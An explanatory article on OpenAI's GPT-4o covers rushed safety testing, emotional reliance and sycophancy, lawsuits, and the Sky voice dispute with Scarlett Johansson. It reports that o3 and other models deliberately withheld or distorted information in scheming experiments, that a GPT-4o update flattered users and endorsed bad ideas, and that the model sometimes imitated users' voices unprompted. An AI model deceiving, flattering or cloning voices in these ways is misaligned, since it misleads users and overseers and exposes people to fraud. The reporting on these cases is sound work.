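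The results soon went out of date. In September 2024 METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and could not confidently set an upper limit on its abilities. Kwa and colleagues at METR estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human about 110 minutes. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes experiments with Apollo Research in which o3, o4-mini and two rival models deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information. In a July 2026 assessment included in its *Scheming research*, Apollo did not find GPT-5.6 Sol substantially riskier than the comparison models.

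### How much time the testers had

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its Preparedness tests of GPT-4o into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter told the paper that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

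OpenAI confirmed much of this. A member of its preparedness team said that the tests had taken place in one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but that a week was enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed in April that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A company spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

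The fallback plan is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor, because it gave the team a way to stop the new version without asking anyone to move the launch. It also suggests that the date mattered more to the company's leaders than time to think about the results. OpenAI had warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the scorecard and advises the leadership, that the group would have little time for its analysis.

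A more serious allegation came that autumn, when the Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), according to Slashdot's summary, described rushed launches and inadequate safety testing. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline through its own sources. One source said the teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. Safety staff asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time, but she said the date could not change because OpenAI wanted to launch before Google's developer conference on 14 May.

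According to this source, the tests were not fully finished or verified at launch, though preliminary results indicated that GPT-4o was safe. A researcher later found that the model might be high risk for persuasion. Under OpenAI's rules, a high score after safeguards would have blocked the release.

OpenAI denied the characterization. It told Kahn and colleagues that it had followed a deliberate process, that the later, higher ratings came from a flaw in the method, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. The last argument is weak, since widespread use would not necessarily reveal a subtle effect on people's opinions. The claim of a flawed method is more plausible, because the published text result was only just above low, and if the high rating were correct, the first tests would have been off by a full level. But OpenAI did not mention the later tests in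 the system card, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

The dates fit most of the employees' account. A final round of testing that lasted seven to nine days before 13 May is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it tested throughout development and again just before launch. The scorecard of 8 May is harder to reconcile with the claim that testing was unfinished five days later. Perhaps the team had its ratings by then and was still checking them, in which case OpenAI published preliminary ratings without saying they were preliminary. Nobody has produced good evidence that the low ratings for hacking, biology or autonomy were wrong, and METR's later work supports the autonomy rating. The employees' case is much stronger on how OpenAI made the decision than on whether GPT-4o was dangerous in the ways the framework covered.

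### Emotional reliance and the end of GPT-4o in ChatGPT

None of the four categories covered the harm that people later blamed on GPT-4o. In the card's section on societal effects, OpenAI reported that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It warned that users might come to need less human contact, which could help lonely people but damage healthy relationships. It also warned that a humanlike voice could make people trust the model too much. OpenAI promised further study but did not score this risk or set a threshold that could have delayed a release.

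In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off before the update went out. Users' attachment to GPT-4o became very public in August 2025, when some wrote about it as a lost friend and protests led OpenAI to bring it back.

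That same month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged their son's dependence on it and helped him plan his death, and they repeat the claim that OpenAI rushed the safety tests. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, arguing that Raine had misused ChatGPT and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits over GPT-4o followed that month, four of them about suicides.

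OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times by the spring of 2025, so these cases do not concern exactly the model it tested in May 2024. The sycophantic version came out after Adam Raine's death. More days of Preparedness testing would probably not have caught the problem, because none of those tests measured how months of conversation affect a vulnerable person.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some of those users protested again. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API.

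## Whose voice the model speaks in, and the dispute over Sky

The old voice pipeline could not have imitated the user, because the model that produced its speech never received the user's audio. GPT-4o does receive it, as tokens that can preserve pitch, accent and breathiness as well as sighs and hums. In recordings of real people, someone who has just spoken usually keeps talking or soon speaks again. A network trained on such recordings probably learns to continue whatever voice it has just received, so a short clip may be enough for it to imitate a speaker who was not in its training data.

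OpenAI relies on this ability to set ChatGPT's voice. It puts a voice sample in the system message, the instructions that the model receives before the user says anything. OpenAI also recognized that if users could upload a recording of somebody and have GPT-4o speak in that person's voice, they could use it for fraud or to spread false information.

In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o answered in a voice like the user's without being asked to. OpenAI did not explain these cases or say how many there were. Each conversation contains at least two voices that the model could continue, the sample in the system message and the user's, and perhaps it occasionally continued the wrong one.

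### Keeping the model to its preset voices

On launch day OpenAI promised to limit GPT-4o's speech to preset voices recorded with actors. During post-training, OpenAI used speech in those voices as the ideal replies, so that the model learned to speak in the voice given in the system message. It also built a classifier, a separate program that checks the speech as GPT-4o produces it and cuts it off if the voice no longer matches the chosen one.

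OpenAI reports that, in English, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice in the test set (a recall of 1.0), and that about 96 of every 100 conversations it stopped contained a real change (a precision of 0.96). In other languages recall was the same and precision was 0.95. OpenAI acknowledged that the system cut off more non-English conversations than necessary.

The test was internal, and OpenAI did not publish its size. The samples included other preset voices, a variety of human speakers and clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt. This mix is sensible because it covers the failure that testers had seen. But a perfect score on a small set proves little. Even if the classifier caught all 300 changed voices in a set, its true miss rate could still be about 1%.

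Precision also depends on how common the problem is. If half of 1,000 test conversations contained a changed voice, the classifier would catch all 500 and wrongly stop about 21 of the other 500, or roughly 4%. If only one conversation in 1,000 went wrong in ordinary use, the classifier would, at the same error rate, stop that one and about 42 harmless ones. OpenAI has not disclosed the real proportions, so the share of stopped conversations that are harmless, 4 in 100 in its test, could be far higher in ordinary use. OpenAI was right to accept some false alarms, because a cloned voice could do serious harm and a dropped conversation is a nuisance.

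The classifier compares speech only with the approved voice, so it would not flag an approved voice that sounds like somebody famous. The complaint about Sky was that it had such a resemblance.

### From the casting call to the withdrawal of Sky

Sky was older than GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the casting team issued a call for actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions in under a week. The team shortlisted 14 and presented its favorites among them to OpenAI, which chose five voices: Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. The actors recorded them in San Francisco in June and July.

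On 11 September 2023 Altman spoke to Scarlett Johansson, the actress who had voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. OpenAI says he discussed adding her as a sixth voice alongside the existing five, but her account, reproduced in *Statement from Scarlett Johansson*, is that he wanted to hire her "to voice the current ChatGPT 4.0 system." She declined a week later. On 25 September OpenAI released the five voices, which were then part of the old voice pipeline. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* reports that users noticed Sky's likeness to Johansson that month.

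Altman contacted Johansson's team again on 10 May 2024. OpenAI says he told them about the upcoming GPT-4o launch and asked whether she might reconsider becoming an additional voice in future. According to Johansson, OpenAI released the system before she and Altman could talk. On 13 May, OpenAI's staff demonstrated GPT-4o speaking as Sky, in a tone that many people found flirtatious. Altman posted the single word "her" on X.

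OpenAI says its talks with Johansson's team about Sky began on 15 May. Her lawyers sent two letters asking how the company had developed the voice. On 19 May OpenAI withdrew Sky, calling this a pause, and published its account of the casting. Johansson made her complaint public the next day. She called the voice "eerily similar" to her own and said that her closest friends could not tell the difference, according to Michigan Public's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024), an NPR report. Altman answered that OpenAI had never intended Sky to sound like her and had cast Sky's actress before approaching Johansson. He apologized for not communicating better.

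OpenAI's post of 19 May did not mention Altman's first approach to Johansson. The company added it on 22 May, two days after she disclosed it. Later reporting supports OpenAI's order of events, but an article about how the company chose its voices should have included the approach.

### Copying, casting and publicity

Much of the argument about Sky confused three separate questions: whether OpenAI had copied Johansson's voice, whether it had looked for a similar one, and whether its publicity invited the comparison. OpenAI has a strong defense against the charge of copying but almost none for its publicity.

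The best evidence on whether OpenAI copied Johansson's voice is a Washington Post investigation, available in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*. The Post reviewed casting documents and recordings and interviewed several people involved. In brief clips from the Sky actress's first voice test, her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. Her agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress. OpenAI supplied the documents and the agent spoke anonymously, so the evidence is not entirely independent. But the casting directors, the agent and the actress would all have had to cooperate in a false story.

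NPR also asked speech researchers at Arizona State University to compare the voices. They took Sky's voice from the May demonstrations and used several AI models to measure its similarity to the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Michigan Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky's than 98% of the others were. That leaves about a dozen voices that were closer, and the models often ranked Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's above hers.

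The researchers also compared individual features. Sky's voice was slightly higher pitched and more expressive, while Johansson's was a little breathier. They estimated the same vocal tract length (the throat, mouth and nasal passages) for both. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical."

So the likeness that listeners heard was real. But the result is poor evidence of copying, because a clone of Johansson's voice should have matched Johansson better than Hathaway. NPR asked about Johansson because so many people had heard a resemblance, which makes her high rank less surprising. IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024) covers another test, in which the software engineer Peter Marreck cloned Johansson's voice with the commercial generator ElevenLabs and compared the clone with Sky.

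Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut down "Her" voice* (2024) noted that it was still unclear whether OpenAI had ever used recordings of Johansson to train or shape Sky. No evidence has emerged that it did. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of public audio, and nobody outside the company can rule out that her films were included. But Sky had already been in use for months in a pipeline that did not use GPT-4o to produce sound.

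It is harder to say whether OpenAI wanted a voice *like* Johansson's. The casting flier was for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices, a description that must fit thousands of people. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, told the Post that Mira Murati was the sole decision-maker and that Altman was on a world tour for much of the casting. Murati told NPR that she'd had to listen to Johansson's voice after hearing the comparison. Neither OpenAI's account nor the Post's report connects Dhariwal with the choice of voices.

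On the other side, *Her* was Altman's favorite film about AI, and he tried to recruit its star two weeks before Sky's release. Michigan Public noted that nobody knew whether he had privately suggested her to the casting team as an inspiration. The flier doesn't rule this out, because such a preference could have come in later, when OpenAI chose from the shortlist. Most likely, Altman wanted Johansson herself, and his staff, without being told to imitate her, had already picked a warm, slightly husky voice because they liked it. But by May 2024 users had been pointing out the likeness for nearly eight months, and OpenAI still put Sky at the center of its biggest demonstration of the year.

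Altman invited the comparison by posting the film's title on the day of the launch, and it is hard to think of another reason for the post. GPT-4o probably strengthened the association too, because it gave Sky an emotional range that the old pipeline lacked. This brought the voice closer to the film's character, even if the actress's own sound had not changed. Murati told NPR that the flirtatious tone was "not preset" and that the model was responding to what people said to it. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had hired a film director to help develop ChatGPT's personality.

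### What Johansson could have argued in court

Under California law, a company can be liable for imitating a famous voice even if it never uses a recording of that voice. The leading case is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a television commercial. When she refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a seller commits a wrong by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. California's publicity statute did not help Midler because the voice in the commercial was another singer's, so she won under common law, the rules judges develop through their decisions.

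In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same court applied the rule to a Doritos radio commercial in which a singer imitated Tom Waits's gravelly voice. It upheld most of a jury award of more than $2 million. Christian Mammen, a lawyer quoted by Android Authority, stressed another part of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the false impression that the celebrity had endorsed the product or was speaking in the advertisement.

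Some of this closely resembles Sky's story. Johansson has a well-known voice, and she turned OpenAI down before it promoted a product with a voice that many people took for hers. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, compared her position to Midler's and told the Post that she might have a strong case. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, thought Altman's post and his two approaches to Johansson counted against OpenAI, but added that a jury would probably have to decide whether listeners could identify Sky as her.

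The main difference is deliberate imitation. Ford's agency told its singer whom to copy, while the Sky actress apparently used her ordinary voice and recorded it before Altman had asked Johansson for anything. Midler and Waits also sued over singing in commercials, whereas Sky was a speaking voice inside a product. A broad ruling for Johansson could also have hurt the actress by letting a celebrity stop her from selling her own voice, which would be harsh. She told the Post in a statement that the backlash sometimes felt personal because "it's just my natural voice."

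Johansson would have had a better argument about the promotion. By May 2024 she had refused and users had noticed the likeness, and OpenAI's chief executive then advertised the new model with the title of her film. On this view, OpenAI could be liable for exploiting an existing resemblance even if it had not hired an impersonator. That would extend *Midler* a long way, and no court has considered the argument in her case.

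Johansson appears never to have sued. TechRadar's *When I heard the released demo, I was shocked, angered*, an opinion piece from August 2026, recounts the two letters and the removal of Sky but mentions no lawsuit. OpenAI had taken the voice down within a week of the demonstration, so she had less to gain from suing.

Radio host David Greene brought a very similar dispute to court in January 2026, when he sued Google in California over the male voice in NotebookLM, a product that can turn documents into spoken discussions. Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice* reports that Google, like OpenAI, says the voice came from a paid professional actor. Greene's complaint cites a software analysis that gave only 53–60% confidence that his recordings were used to train the voice.

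Google moved the lawsuit to federal court, arguing that copyright law overrode Greene's claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sent it back to state court on 23 July in *Greene v Google LLC et al REMAND order* (2026), without deciding whether Google had done anything wrong. Greene's lawyers say in Boies Schiller Flexner's *BSF Team Secures Early Victory for David Greene in AI Voice Lawsuit* that the judge saw the claims as concerning the alleged misuse of his personal attributes. Book narrators and others have also sued over the use of their voices to develop AI. Google and Meta asked federal judges in August to dismiss those cases, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

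### Digital replicas and the NO FAKES Act

Johansson had called for legislation in her statement. The main federal proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a right to control computer-generated replicas of their voice and appearance. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) traces it from a 2023 discussion draft through bills in 2024 and 2025 to a fourth version, which its sponsors introduced on 20 May 2026. Donaldson's *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026) explains that, until Congress acts, people must rely on a patchwork of state laws, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

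The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Senator Ted Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Cruz had voted for the bill in committee and offered to keep working on it, but worried about its effect on free speech, including satire. His objection left the bill without a vote by the full Senate. Congress has made it a crime to publish sexually explicit images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but that law would not cover a case like Sky.

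The NO FAKES Act might not have covered Sky either. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person's voice. Because the definition does not require deliberate imitation, a claim would be easier than under *Midler*. But a company like OpenAI would generally be liable only if it knew the replica was unauthorized or willfully avoided knowing. OpenAI would have replied that Sky was an authorized replica of a different woman. It could also have pointed to the models that ranked Hathaway and Russell closer to Sky than Johansson, though a jury might have given more weight to Johansson's friends.

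As introduced in May 2026, the bill would apply only to conduct after its enactment, so it could not help Johansson with a dispute from 2024. It would also preserve state claims that predate January 2025 and concern digital replicas. A performer in her position could therefore probably still rely on *Midler*, but would have to prove that the company deliberately imitated her.
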